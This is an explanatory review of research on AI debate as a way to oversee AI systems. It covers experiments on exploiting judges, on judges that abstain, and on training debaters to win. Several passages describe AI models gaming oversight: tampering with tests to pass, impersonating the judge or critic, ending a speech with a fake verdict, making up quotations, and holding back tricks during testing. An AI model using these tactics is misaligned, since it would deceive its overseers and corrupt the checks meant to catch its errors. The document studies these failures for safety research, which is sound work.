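Even when an opinion can't be graded as right or wrong, a researcher can check the facts that the persuader uses. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 when its speed and length were limited in the way that let coached debaters tie with it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's feeling that it had lied was 0.05.

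This is worrying for debate, because a judge who can't tell true claims from false ones will tend to favour whoever makes more claims. A word limit helps, but a debater can still fill it with short, confident claims that would each take a paragraph to refute.

### When a judge ought to be persuaded

When a debater changes a judge's mind about a matter of opinion, the judge may have had a good reason to change it, so the change alone doesn't prove manipulation. For example, someone who stops eating chicken after reading about conditions on chicken farms hasn't necessarily been tricked.

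In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) discuss this problem in law. They argue that a judge "must be persuadable, but not unduly so." A judge who never responds to a compelling argument or always agrees with the most convincing advocate is a bad judge. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, assuming that competent experts could reasonably disagree about them. AI advocates of varying quality wrote arguments for both sides, and Suttle and Lillis measured how much an AI judge's verdict depended on which advocate had written the arguments.

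But a better lawyer often finds better reasons. If the verdict follows the better lawyer, the judge may be responding to those reasons or to the way the lawyer presents them. The same is true of the strong debater's 20-point advantage if the questions are matters of opinion. A thoughtful judge might also have awarded some of those wins. It wouldn't settle the matter if the judge later changed back, either. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but people forget good reasons too.

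One solution is to give both sides the same reasons. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave AI judges pairs of answers with the same content, but added source labels and other signs of citation to one of them. The judges could declare a tie, and should always have done so. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 instead preferred the decorated answer 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Neither answer had a better argument, so these preferences are good evidence that a debater could exploit the judges.

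The objection is also much weaker when every option is wrong. For example, no reason, however thoughtful, can make 7 × 8 equal 54. Tests with two wrong answers are therefore better evidence of judge exploitation than tests on matters of opinion.

### Two wrong answers

No published debate experiment seems to have made both debaters defend wrong answers, but researchers have tested AI models outside debate on questions with no correct answer. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took multiple-choice mathematics questions with ten options and deleted the correct one. They told the models to abstain if no option was valid. Models lost a point for a wrong choice and nothing for abstaining. The nine models still chose a wrong option between 10% and 52% of the time.

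Ignorance explains only some of these errors. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 96.7% of the original questions correctly. When the correct option was removed from questions it had answered correctly every time, it still chose a wrong option 19.4% of the time. The wording of the instructions mattered more than the size of the penalty. Gemini 3.0 Flash made this mistake on 9.1% of the questions it had reliably solved, but on 31.2% when the instructions mentioned only the penalty and not the possibility that every option was wrong.

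A debate might make such mistakes rarer. Each debater has to lie about its own answer but can tell the truth about its opponent's. The judge would hear sound objections to both 54 and 58, and could reject both answers. If refuting a lie is easier than telling one, as Irving and colleagues hoped, both debaters should lose. A judge who goes by general impressions would instead pick whichever debater sounded more impressive.

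*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses a similar method for programming, with automated tests in place of the judge. It alters the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A program can then pass only by breaking the instructions, for example by tampering with the tests or by recognising them and returning the expected output. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time, but only 9% when it could stop and flag the task for a human. The same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. A model that cheats when it has no other way to finish may report the problem if it can.

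The label "no valid answer" needs checking as carefully as any other answer key. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used the same tasks and had to drop 54 of 348 in one group and 66 of 348 in another because the alterations had broken the test files. Kim and Jung removed questions where one of the remaining options might still have been right.

### Letting the judge decline to decide

Most debate experiments force the judge to choose an answer. The framework in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* would let a debate end undecided if neither side presented a complete, convincing case. This rule is meant to stop debaters from winning by confusing the judge with obfuscated arguments, which are so complicated that nobody can find the flaw even if there is one. But the experiments in the update still made the judge pick one of two answers, so they don't show whether the rule works.

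Allowing undecided verdicts also helps in training. If a confused judge tends to side with the more fluent debater, forcing a verdict rewards fluency, while an undecided verdict can reward neither side. But a debater who is about to lose could gain by creating enough confusion for a draw, so experimenters should check whether undecided verdicts become more common on questions that have a clear answer.

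AI judges may call a claim supported or refuted even when they can answer that the evidence conflicts. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave AI judges factual claims with evidence and let them answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" or "not enough information". One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear certain masks for a long time. The claim was labelled "conflicting", but a panel of three AI judges called it refuted, with an average confidence of 96%.

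Across 150 claims labelled "conflicting", four individual judges each picked a side between 21% and 48% of the time. When Xu asked two of them separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, they identified the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had picked a side, apparently without it affecting their verdicts. These labels may be unreliable, since nobody has independently checked how consistently people apply them.

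In *Thumb on the scale* (2026), AI judges could indicate that they weren't sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), models chose from lists of plausible wrong answers plus "none of the above". They picked "none of the above" on 79% to 88% of questions drawn from Wikipedia, but on only 7% to 37% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. An experimenter can't assume that a judge that abstains properly on one subject will do so on another.

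When the evidence is missing, a judge may still answer from prior knowledge. For this reason, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) is cautious about verdicts given without evidence. Newly written stories about invented people would help, because a model couldn't have memorised them.

### Making abstention worthwhile

The incentives have to make abstention sensible. Suppose a judge earns $r$ for a right verdict, loses $c$ for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. If the judge thinks its preferred answer has probability $p$ of being right, it should answer only if

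$$pr-(1-p)c>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c}{r+c}.$$

Kim and Jung gave 4 points for a right answer and took away 1 for a wrong one, so a model should answer whenever it was more than 20% confident. Under that scoring, a judge that knew one of two answers was correct would never have reason to abstain, because its preferred answer would always be at least 50% likely. To make the judge abstain below 75% confidence, a wrong verdict has to lose three times as many points as a right one earns. Parrish and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with human judges in two-turn debates. They changed the payments to encourage abstention and told the judges that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task.

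A judge who always abstained would get a perfect score on unanswerable questions but be useless. Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they gave judges strict instructions to ignore citations. The judges stopped preferring answers decorated with citations, but they also declared ties between some answers even though human annotators agreed that one was better. The test should therefore mix answerable and unanswerable questions without telling the judge which are which. A judge who abstains on 80% of the unanswerable questions and 10% of the answerable ones is discriminating well. If the judge also abstains on 75% of the answerable questions, it is mostly reluctant to decide.

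### A design that would be cheap to run

The QuALITY story questions already contain most of what such a test needs, because each one originally came with three wrong answers. An experimenter could make three versions of every question:

- the right answer against a wrong one, with the whole story available to the debaters
- two wrong answers, with the whole story available
- the right answer against a wrong one, with the decisive passage deleted from the story

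People should first check that the second version has no defensible answer and that readers can't work out the answer to the third from the rest of the story. The same strong and weak debaters would then argue every version, swapping sides, and the judge could choose either answer, reject both or say that it can't tell. Each version should go to a different judge or a fresh copy of the same model.

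The judge should also answer each version without a debate. Suppose it rejects both wrong answers 80% of the time without a debate, 85% after a debate between equals and 50% when one debater is much stronger. Debate helps this judge a little when the sides are evenly matched, but a much stronger debater can leave it less accurate than it was with no debate. If most of the additional wrong verdicts favour the stronger debater, its skill is the likely cause. If they are split evenly between the two debaters, the mismatch may only have made the debate harder to follow.

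## Raising the pressure to persuade without training

A debater may seem honest only because it has not yet found the judge's weaknesses. One way to find out is to gradually make the debaters better at winning and measure the judge's accuracy at each step. This raises the optimisation pressure, which is how hard an experimenter selects or trains an AI's outputs to win the judge's approval.

The easiest way to add pressure is best-of-N, which samples N outputs and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The model doesn't change. Here are invented results for one debater and two judges.

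| Drafts per speech | Win rate against the original debater | Accuracy of Judge A | Accuracy of Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 62% | 75% | 67% |
| 16 | 71% | 79% | 60% |

The win rate rises with both judges because selection rewards winning. Judge A's accuracy also rises, which suggests truth-tracking, while Judge B's falls, which is evidence of judge exploitation. If the win rate had not risen, selection would have added no pressure to persuade, and we could not use the accuracy figures to tell truth-tracking from exploitation.

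Best-of-N finds things that a model writes only occasionally. Suppose 5% of a debater's drafts contain a trick that fools the judge. The chance that at least one draft contains it is 5% with one draft, 19% with four and 56% with sixteen. But an honest debater who quotes the decisive line of a story in 5% of drafts benefits in the same way. Accuracy rises or falls depending on which side gains more from the extra drafts.

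### Twenty debaters in a tournament

Khan and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind, using the stories that their judges couldn't read. They built 20 debaters from four language models. Some used best-of-N, and others used critique-and-refinement, where another model writes several critiques of a draft and the debater rewrites it using the most helpful one. GPT-4 Turbo picked the most persuasive drafts without seeing the story. It was also the main judge, so the selection favored drafts that would persuade that judge in particular.

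Each debater played four matches against other debaters and received an Elo rating based on the results. Khan and colleagues then measured judge accuracy on different questions, with each debater arguing against a copy of itself. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Greater persuasive skill also helped debaters more when they defended the right answer than when they defended a wrong one.

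However, a debater's rating depended most on which language model it used. GPT-4 Turbo is a better reader than GPT-3.5 as well as a better persuader, and it may have found more of the decisive quotes. The upward trend therefore combines the effect of using more capable models with the effect of putting more pressure on the same model. Only the second effect helps a developer predict what will happen when training pushes a given model to win.

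Consultancy went the other way. As Khan and colleagues selected harder for persuasive consultants, the judge became less accurate. Some of this is arithmetic. As before, $h$ and $f$ are the judge's chances of accepting a right and a wrong answer. If a coin flip decides which answer the consultant defends, the win rate is $w = \tfrac{1}{2}(h+f)$, and the judge's accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(h + 1 - f) = \tfrac{1}{2} + h - w.$$

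Since $h$ can't exceed 1, accuracy can't exceed $1.5 - w$. A consultant who wins 80% of the time limits the judge to 70% accuracy, and one who always wins leaves the judge at 50%. Khan and colleagues added that last case to their data as a point before fitting a trend line. The added point is correct, but it makes the line a poor measure of how quickly accuracy fell in the experiment.

Selection helped consultants more when they defended a wrong answer than a right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left less room for improvement.

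An experimenter should also test the debaters on judges that played no part in the selection. A trick that works on only one model will raise the win rate with that model but have little effect on other judges. When Khan and colleagues also used Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges, stronger debaters still produced more accurate verdicts. A quirk of GPT-4 Turbo is therefore unlikely to explain the trend, though this test could have missed a weakness that all three models share.

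Human judges heard only the strongest debaters and consultants, which used GPT-4 Turbo and the best of 16 drafts. The judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% accurate with consultancy. This is a good result for debate, but it covers only one level of pressure, so it doesn't show whether people become more or less accurate as debaters improve. Khan and colleagues found that when people judged a debate wrongly, the most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually a bad choice of quotes. Better debaters might fix that. The trend for model judges is a poor guide to the trend for people, since Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgments through debate and weaker AI models didn't.

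### Weaker trends and simpler explanations

Kenton and colleagues repeated the tournament in 2024 with five debaters on nine sets of questions. When they hid an article from the judge, the judge again reached more accurate verdicts with stronger debaters, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than Khan and colleagues had found. On text questions with nothing hidden, the debaters differed less in rating and accuracy, perhaps because a judge who can see the whole question depends less on what the debaters say. Every debater did better when defending the right answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with skill.

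In one comparison, Kenton and colleagues raised the pressure to persuade without changing the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a higher Elo rating when it used the best of four drafts, but the judge wasn't significantly more accurate. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. It is very weak evidence, because choosing among four drafts adds little pressure, and the debater's own model, rather than the judge, made the choice.

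The ratings may be slightly misleading. Both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than expected from its general ability, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that judges prefer writing by models from their own family. If so, a debater could gain rating points by resembling the judge, which is a form of judge exploitation.

An upward trend can also come from including some very bad debaters. Reedi, in *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, raised the pressure by evolving the debaters' instructions. Thirty-five sets of instructions, or strategies, competed in seven families such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Reedi discarded the worse half of each family, had a language model write variations on the rest, and repeated this for 20 generations. In one run with ten questions, the correlation between a strategy's Elo rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions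 was 0.89. But one family was deliberately inept, and there Reedi kept the worst strategies instead. Including it probably makes the correlation look much stronger than it is among competent debaters. In another run, with 100 questions, the rational strategies led until deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations.

In preliminary experiments at New York University, researchers found the upward trend with 16 debaters and then reproduced it without any debate. They varied the language model, the number of drafts and the training, and compared three arrangements:

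- **Debate:** the judge reads a speech for each answer, by debaters that learned to win when the judge sees both.
- **Double consultancy:** the judge also reads both speeches together, but their writers learned to persuade a judge who would see only one.
- **Ensembled consultancy:** the judge reads each one-sided speech separately, and the researchers average the two verdicts.

Debate beat ensembled consultancy but did no better than double consultancy, and accuracy rose with skill at nearly the same rate in both. So the trend may come from reading good arguments for both answers side by side, with or without rebuttal. But these debates lasted only one round, and the debaters could not answer each other. Longer debates would make the comparison much more informative.

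The same researchers found some very simple ways to exploit GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. One was to begin and end the dishonest speech by restating the question and asserting its answer as correct, for example that the correct answer to how many children a man had was six. This raised the judge's error rate by 10 percentage points. Ending the speech with a fake verdict in the judge's own format worked equally well. Neither trick had any effect after they fine-tuned the judge, mostly on human verdicts.

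With the fine-tuned judge, more skilful consultants no longer reduced accuracy, and may have increased it slightly. The researchers think this is because fine-tuning removed the judge's tendency to agree with the consultant. GPT-4 Turbo had agreed with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants 80% to 92% of the time, which by the formula above limits accuracy to between 58% and 70%. How much harm persuasive consultants do therefore depends heavily on the judge.

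### Selecting solutions and critiques together

These experiments all gave the debaters two answers to argue about. Arcadia Alignment instead let a proposer write its own solutions, and looked at whether selection made those solutions more often correct. A critic attacks each solution, so there are two players to put under pressure. The procedure, called nested best-of-N, has five steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a question, and 50 critiques of each solution.
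2. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judges all 2,500 pairs. It answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct, and the probability it gives to "yes" is the pair's score.
3. For each solution, the experimenters calculate the average score it would get if the critic drew $m$ critiques and used the most damaging one.
4. They calculate how often the proposer would submit each solution if it drew $n$ solutions and kept the one with the highest score from step 3.
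5. They use the answer key to find the proposal accuracy.

One set of samples is enough for every level of pressure. If a solution has rank $r$ out of 50, with 50 the best, the proposer submits it with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{50}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{50}\right)^n.$$

The first term is the chance that none of the $n$ draws ranks higher than this solution, and the second is the chance that they all rank lower. With $n=1$, the proposer submits the top solution 2% of the time. With $n=10$, it does so 18% of the time, and 89% of its submissions come from the top ten solutions.

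A small invented example shows why it might help to select critiques as well.

| | Score after critique 1 | Critique 2 | Critique 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right solution | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Wrong solution | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Only critique 3 identifies the mistake in the wrong solution. If the critic picks critiques at random, the proposer submits the wrong solution because it has the higher average. The proposer submits the right solution if the critic always uses its most damaging critique.

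Arcadia Alignment tried this on 28 questions from three sets: LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (an earlier version of the grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof). In a longer version, the proposer could also write a rebuttal to each critique.

| | LiveCodeBench | ARC-AGI-1 | Lean proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting solutions without a critic | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose about 20 points | Some judge exploitation |
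| Adding a critic | Accuracy improved | Accuracy improved | Accuracy improved |
| Adding a rebuttal as well | Improved further | Improved further | Got worse |
| Debate compared with more thinking by the proposer | Debate better | Debate better | More thinking better |

Without a critic on LiveCodeBench, the proposer's win rate went up while its solutions got worse, which is the pattern of Judge B. This shows that the selection was strong enough to exploit this judge, so weak pressure is a less likely explanation for why accuracy held up when a critic was present.

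Solutions improved about as much when the proposer faced ordinary critiques as when it faced the most damaging critique selected from ten. If this holds up, a developer could get most of the benefit of debate by training only the proposer, against a critic that merely follows instructions. The result fits reasonably well with Elasky and colleagues' finding that a single independent critique gave their judges most of the benefit of a full debate.

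The critic that Arcadia Alignment calls unoptimised is stronger than the name suggests, because each solution's score is the average over all 50 of its critiques, so a single misleading critique has little effect. A follow-up analysis separated the effect of averaging from the effect of selecting damaging critiques. Averaging helped a lot, and selection helped very little except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A training run that used one critique per solution wouldn't benefit from averaging, and might gain more from a better critic.

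The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Only ten of the questions came from LiveCodeBench. Selecting the critiques helped on five of them, where the better critiques contained an input that broke the program. It did harm on another, because even the best critiques contained no such input. The number of questions was small because the longer version needed about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question. Arcadia Alignment had picked questions that Sonnet usually failed, but 30 questions chosen less strictly gave similar results.

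One of its examples of a successful critique is less reassuring than it looks. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a tree-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one example in the question. An ordinary critique included no case where the formula failed, and the judge scored the solution 0.59. In the most damaging critique, the critic tested a centre point with two neighbours and said that the right answer was 4 but the formula gave 6. The score fell to zero.

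The formula does give 6, but the right answer is 5. The walker reaches one neighbour in one step and then takes four more on average to reach the other. So the critique won with a miscalculation that happened to support the right verdict. The judge answered with a single word and probably didn't check the arithmetic. If it didn't, a similar mistake could have led it to reject a correct solution. The ordinary critique had tried the same network and miscalculated the answer as 6, which made the formula look right.

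### Playing the pixel game perfectly

Language models don't search for the best possible argument, so nobody knows how much more persuasive they could become. But in a simple enough game, a computer can calculate the best possible play. A 2026 experiment did this with a new version of Irving and colleagues' pixel game. Each image has 36 cells, and the judge, a small image classifier, receives only four. A consultant names what the image shows and picks all four cells. In a debate, a critic picks two of the four and tries to lower the judge's confidence in the consultant's answer.

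The experimenters controlled the pressure with quantilizers, which rank the available moves and pick at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ every move is equally likely, and as $q$ shrinks the player approaches perfect play. No move becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under random choice. Best-of-N has a similar limit. An output can be chosen only if it is among the $N$ samples, so its probability can grow at most $N$-fold.

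The judge was trained on randomly chosen cells and then kept fixed. The six sets of images were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10), and an altered version of each without the simplest statistical clues. The table gives the share of images that the player named correctly.

| Images | Random cells | Consultancy, perfect play | Debate, perfect play | Classifier that sees the whole image |
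|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| FashionMNIST, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

As the pressure increased, consultancy lost between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points. The consultant could see the whole image, but it named whatever it could most easily persuade the judge to accept, and a perfect player can find the rare set of four cells that makes a shoe look like a shirt. Debate's results stayed about the same because the critic could counter such a set by choosing the other two cells.

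However, debate barely outperformed random cells. In the random condition, the player names the answer the judge would find most likely on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells, so the judge gets no help from a skilled player. Even at its best level of pressure, debate beat this average by no more than 2.9 points, and it remained well below the classifier that is given the whole image. The critic protected the judge from being fooled but did little to help it find the truth. Averaging also accounted for most of the critic's value in Arcadia Alignment's experiment, so a plain average of the judge's scores seems a sensible baseline for any test of debate.

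Averaging works here because random cells usually point to the right answer. Random lines from a long book seldom answer a specific question about it, so a debater who knows where to look should help more there.

The experimenters then trained judges on the cells that the players actually chose. When these judges could also see the player's answer, the advantage of debate disappeared. On MNIST, players were right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and 93.4% to 94.1% in two-turn debates, depending on the scoring rule. On the altered FashionMNIST images, they were right 75.5% of the time in consultancy and 75.4% to 76.2% in two-turn debates. Four-turn debates did worse on both sets, and the experimenters couldn't explain why.

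The trained judges mostly believed the player's answer, but doubted it often enough that players usually didn't benefit from lying. Training may not fully explain this, because the players were also weaker. To save time, each consultant searched only 1,296 sets of cells per image, about 2% of the total, so it may have missed the sets that would have fooled even a trained judge.

This experiment and the New York University one suggest that persuasive consultants do much less harm once the judge has learned to expect them. Some of debate's lead over consultancy in earlier studies may therefore be due to unprepared judges. Preparing human judges in the same way would be slower, and an AI may eventually use tricks that the training examples didn't include.

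### Extending the curve to stronger debaters

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to project what happens at levels of persuasive skill that no experiment has reached. They gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater, and compared both with the model's general ability, measured by a public leaderboard. On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. On the fourth, general ability made little difference to either.

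This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that judges don't get worse as debaters become more capable. The result is more modest than that of Khan and colleagues, who found that judges got better.

Engels and colleagues then extended the trends to an AI 400 points above its overseer in general ability. They estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time with debate, compared with 9% to 14% in three other games, such as finding a hidden backdoor in a program. Debate's rate is higher only because its judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing, so 51.7% means that the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. The estimate also assumes that the trends continue as straight lines, which can't predict the point at which exploitation begins.

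In the image experiment, the judge's verdicts at first became more accurate on five of the six sets of images as the consultant improved, because the consultant was choosing more informative cells. Accuracy peaked between 78% and 95% of the way to perfect play and then fell. An experimenter who had stopped halfway would have reported that pressure made the judge more accurate. The players' answers became less accurate almost from the start, so proposal accuracy gave a much earlier warning than judge accuracy.

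Arcadia Alignment saw hints of a similar turn, with some of its accuracy curves beginning to bend downwards even with a critic. It expects a curve's slope to carry over to real training better than its height, because Gao and colleagues found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning follow similar curves, with reinforcement learning going further along them. Arcadia Alignment is less sure about two-player games, since that work had only one player. In a training study, Kenton and colleagues also suggest that how fast the judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it was to begin with.

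Best-of-N is especially likely to miss rare tricks. If a model writes a certain trick once in a million drafts, choosing the best of 20 can raise its frequency to at most one in 50,000, so the trick will almost certainly not appear in a test with 28 questions. Training, by contrast, carries what works on one question over to the next. A trick that succeeds a few times becomes more common, which gives it more chances to succeed, until the model uses it everywhere.

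Questions about short stories and school mathematics also offer few chances to build obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw but are too complicated for anyone to find it. More pressure to persuade on these questions therefore wouldn't reveal much about such arguments. Geoffrey Irving thinks that later oversight experiments have been too underpowered to detect them, and he wants new sets of questions designed to provoke them.

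Finally, a curve can mislead if the debater holds back. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to show to argue that a debate-trained AI is safe. One requirement is evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. A model that deliberately avoided its most effective tricks during testing would produce a reassuring curve at every value of N, because selection can only choose among the drafts the model writes.

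## Tracking hidden accuracy while the debaters are trained

Because training can turn a rare trick into a habit, an experimenter has to keep measuring accuracy as the model changes. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the judge. If its error rates then change, the cause must lie in what the AIs write.
2. Divide the questions into one set for training and another for testing.
3. Reward the AIs with the judge's approval, and keep the answer key out of the training.
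4. Save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. Run each checkpoint on the test questions and record the average reward, the proposal accuracy and both kinds of judge error.
5. Repeat the run without a critic, as a one-sided baseline, and with the answer key as the reward (RLVR), as an approximate ceiling.

| Proposer's reward | Proposal accuracy | Judge errors | Likely explanation |
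|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Steady | The proposer is learning to solve the problems |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Accepts more wrong proposals | The proposer is exploiting the judge |
| Falls | Rises | Rejects more correct proposals | The critic is exploiting the judge, but the proposer is still learning |
| Flat | Flat | Steady | Training may have changed very little |

The reward and the accuracy are related by a simple formula. As before, $q$ is the share of proposals that are correct, and $h$ and $f$ are the judge's chances of accepting a correct and a wrong one. The judge's approval rate is $qh+(1-q)f$, so

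$$\text{approval} - \text{accuracy} = (1-q)f - q(1-h).$$

The first term counts wrong proposals that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct ones that it rejects. The two can cancel, so the log should include both. If the judge wrongly accepts 20% of all proposals and wrongly rejects another 20%, approval equals accuracy even though 40% of the verdicts are wrong.

### The first gain from training

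*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to find that training debaters to win made a judge more accurate. The researchers used the QuALITY stories and assigned each debater a side. The judge's confidence served as the reward, so that confidence had to be well calibrated. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time, so the researchers fine-tuned it on human verdicts.

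The debater was a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and the experimenters played out the rest of the debate from each. They trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that side. The training method is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs.

During training, the debater's win rate against its other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. The consultants' win rate rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. Since consultants were assigned correct and incorrect answers equally often, this means their win rate rose by about 14 points for both. Arnesen and colleagues also tried an untrained GPT-4o as the judge. Its verdicts matched the trained judge's closely for the debaters (a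 correlation of 0.98 between win rates) but much less so for the consultants (0.51), who had probably learned some quirks of the trained judge.

These debaters couldn't choose which answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate improves a model's own answers. Julian Michael made this point in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He said researchers had made the supervisor more accurate, but their goal is to train more accurate models.

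### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in 2026. A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, the solver, and Bob, the critic, under different instructions. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that favoured her, and Bob's was the remaining share. Both players could reason privately at any length, but Bob lost points if his critique exceeded the run's limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. In the baseline, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge saw only Alice's solution.

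| Training method | Judge's approval | MCC (how well verdicts match the labels) | Proposal accuracy | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | Kept rising | Fell steadily | Rose, then fell | 72.6% |
| Debate | Rose more slowly | Stayed stable for much longer | Rose, then levelled off | 74.7% |
| Answer key (RLVR) | Not used | Not used | Rose, then levelled off | 77.3% |

The 2-point difference between the peaks matters less than the stability, since a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop.

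One solution from late in the baseline run shows what the judge had started to accept. In the problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch we learn only that the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Alice assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and that the secretary would type it first after lunch. The order then depends only on which of letters 1 to 7 are left, which gives $2^7=128$.

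But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters are left, letter 9 can be missing from the order or take any of $k+1$ places in it, so the right answer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704.$$

Alice had padded her solution with made-up remarks in which Bob and the judge found nothing wrong. The real judge repeated her steps and called the reasoning sound. About 30% of the way through the baseline run, roughly 90% of her solutions impersonated the judge or Bob, and nearly all did by the 60% point. Over the run, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

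When Alice faced a critic, she still took shortcuts but didn't develop these habits. Some of Bob's critiques were the kind debate is supposed to produce. In one problem, Alice had to minimise an expression involving three positive numbers, which she treated as the roots of a cubic equation. Bob correctly pointed out that the equation has only one real root at her supposed minimum, so the three numbers can't exist. The judge rejected her answer.

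Some caution is needed because the baseline had three runs, debate had four that differed in word limits or instructions, and RLVR had only one. Kenton and colleagues also used the same test answers to find each run's peak and estimate its height, which tends to inflate every peak slightly.

The speed of training worries me more. Debate used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. At any given step, debate had therefore probably changed Alice less than the baseline had, so it may have partly delayed exploitation rather than prevented it. Delay is unlikely to explain everything, because matches between checkpoints suggest that Alice stopped getting better at winning after about 40% of the run, and Bob after about 25%. Training a baseline at the same lower rate would show how much the speed matters.

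### Why the critic needed a word limit

Adding a critic didn't prevent exploitation by itself. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that, in preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge exploitation by default unless the designers restrict the players.

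Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes and can tailor his attack to it, whereas Alice has to prepare for any attack. But Kenton and colleagues suspect the problem is more general, and that a model trained hard against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless something else in the process prevents it.

The 150-word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. Changing Bob's instructions would have been less restrictive, but it didn't work. The default instructions called Bob an honest broker and told him to confirm correct solutions, while another version told him to make the strongest case against Alice. Both versions of Bob ended up equally adversarial and prone to quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, because his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected a solution.

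Several other remedies failed too. When the judge compared two of Alice's solutions side by side, exploitation set in faster than in the baseline. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and fell faster. Debates that allowed draws, or used a critic that didn't learn, were no better than having no critic.

The fixed critic's failure is surprising because optimising the critic added little in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments. Averaging over many critiques may have helped the fixed critic there, or best-of-N may have optimised the proposer too weakly to expose a fixed critic's weaknesses.

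Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to reward Bob for leading the judge to the right verdict, while Alice stayed fixed, but he improved only slowly. When they rewarded him for classifying the solutions himself, he learned to do it reasonably well. Bob could therefore learn to recognise many of the right answers, but had difficulty learning to persuade this judge. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from.

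### A weaker judge and dishonest players

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words. Even with a word limit, Bob now won by bluffing. He made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him.

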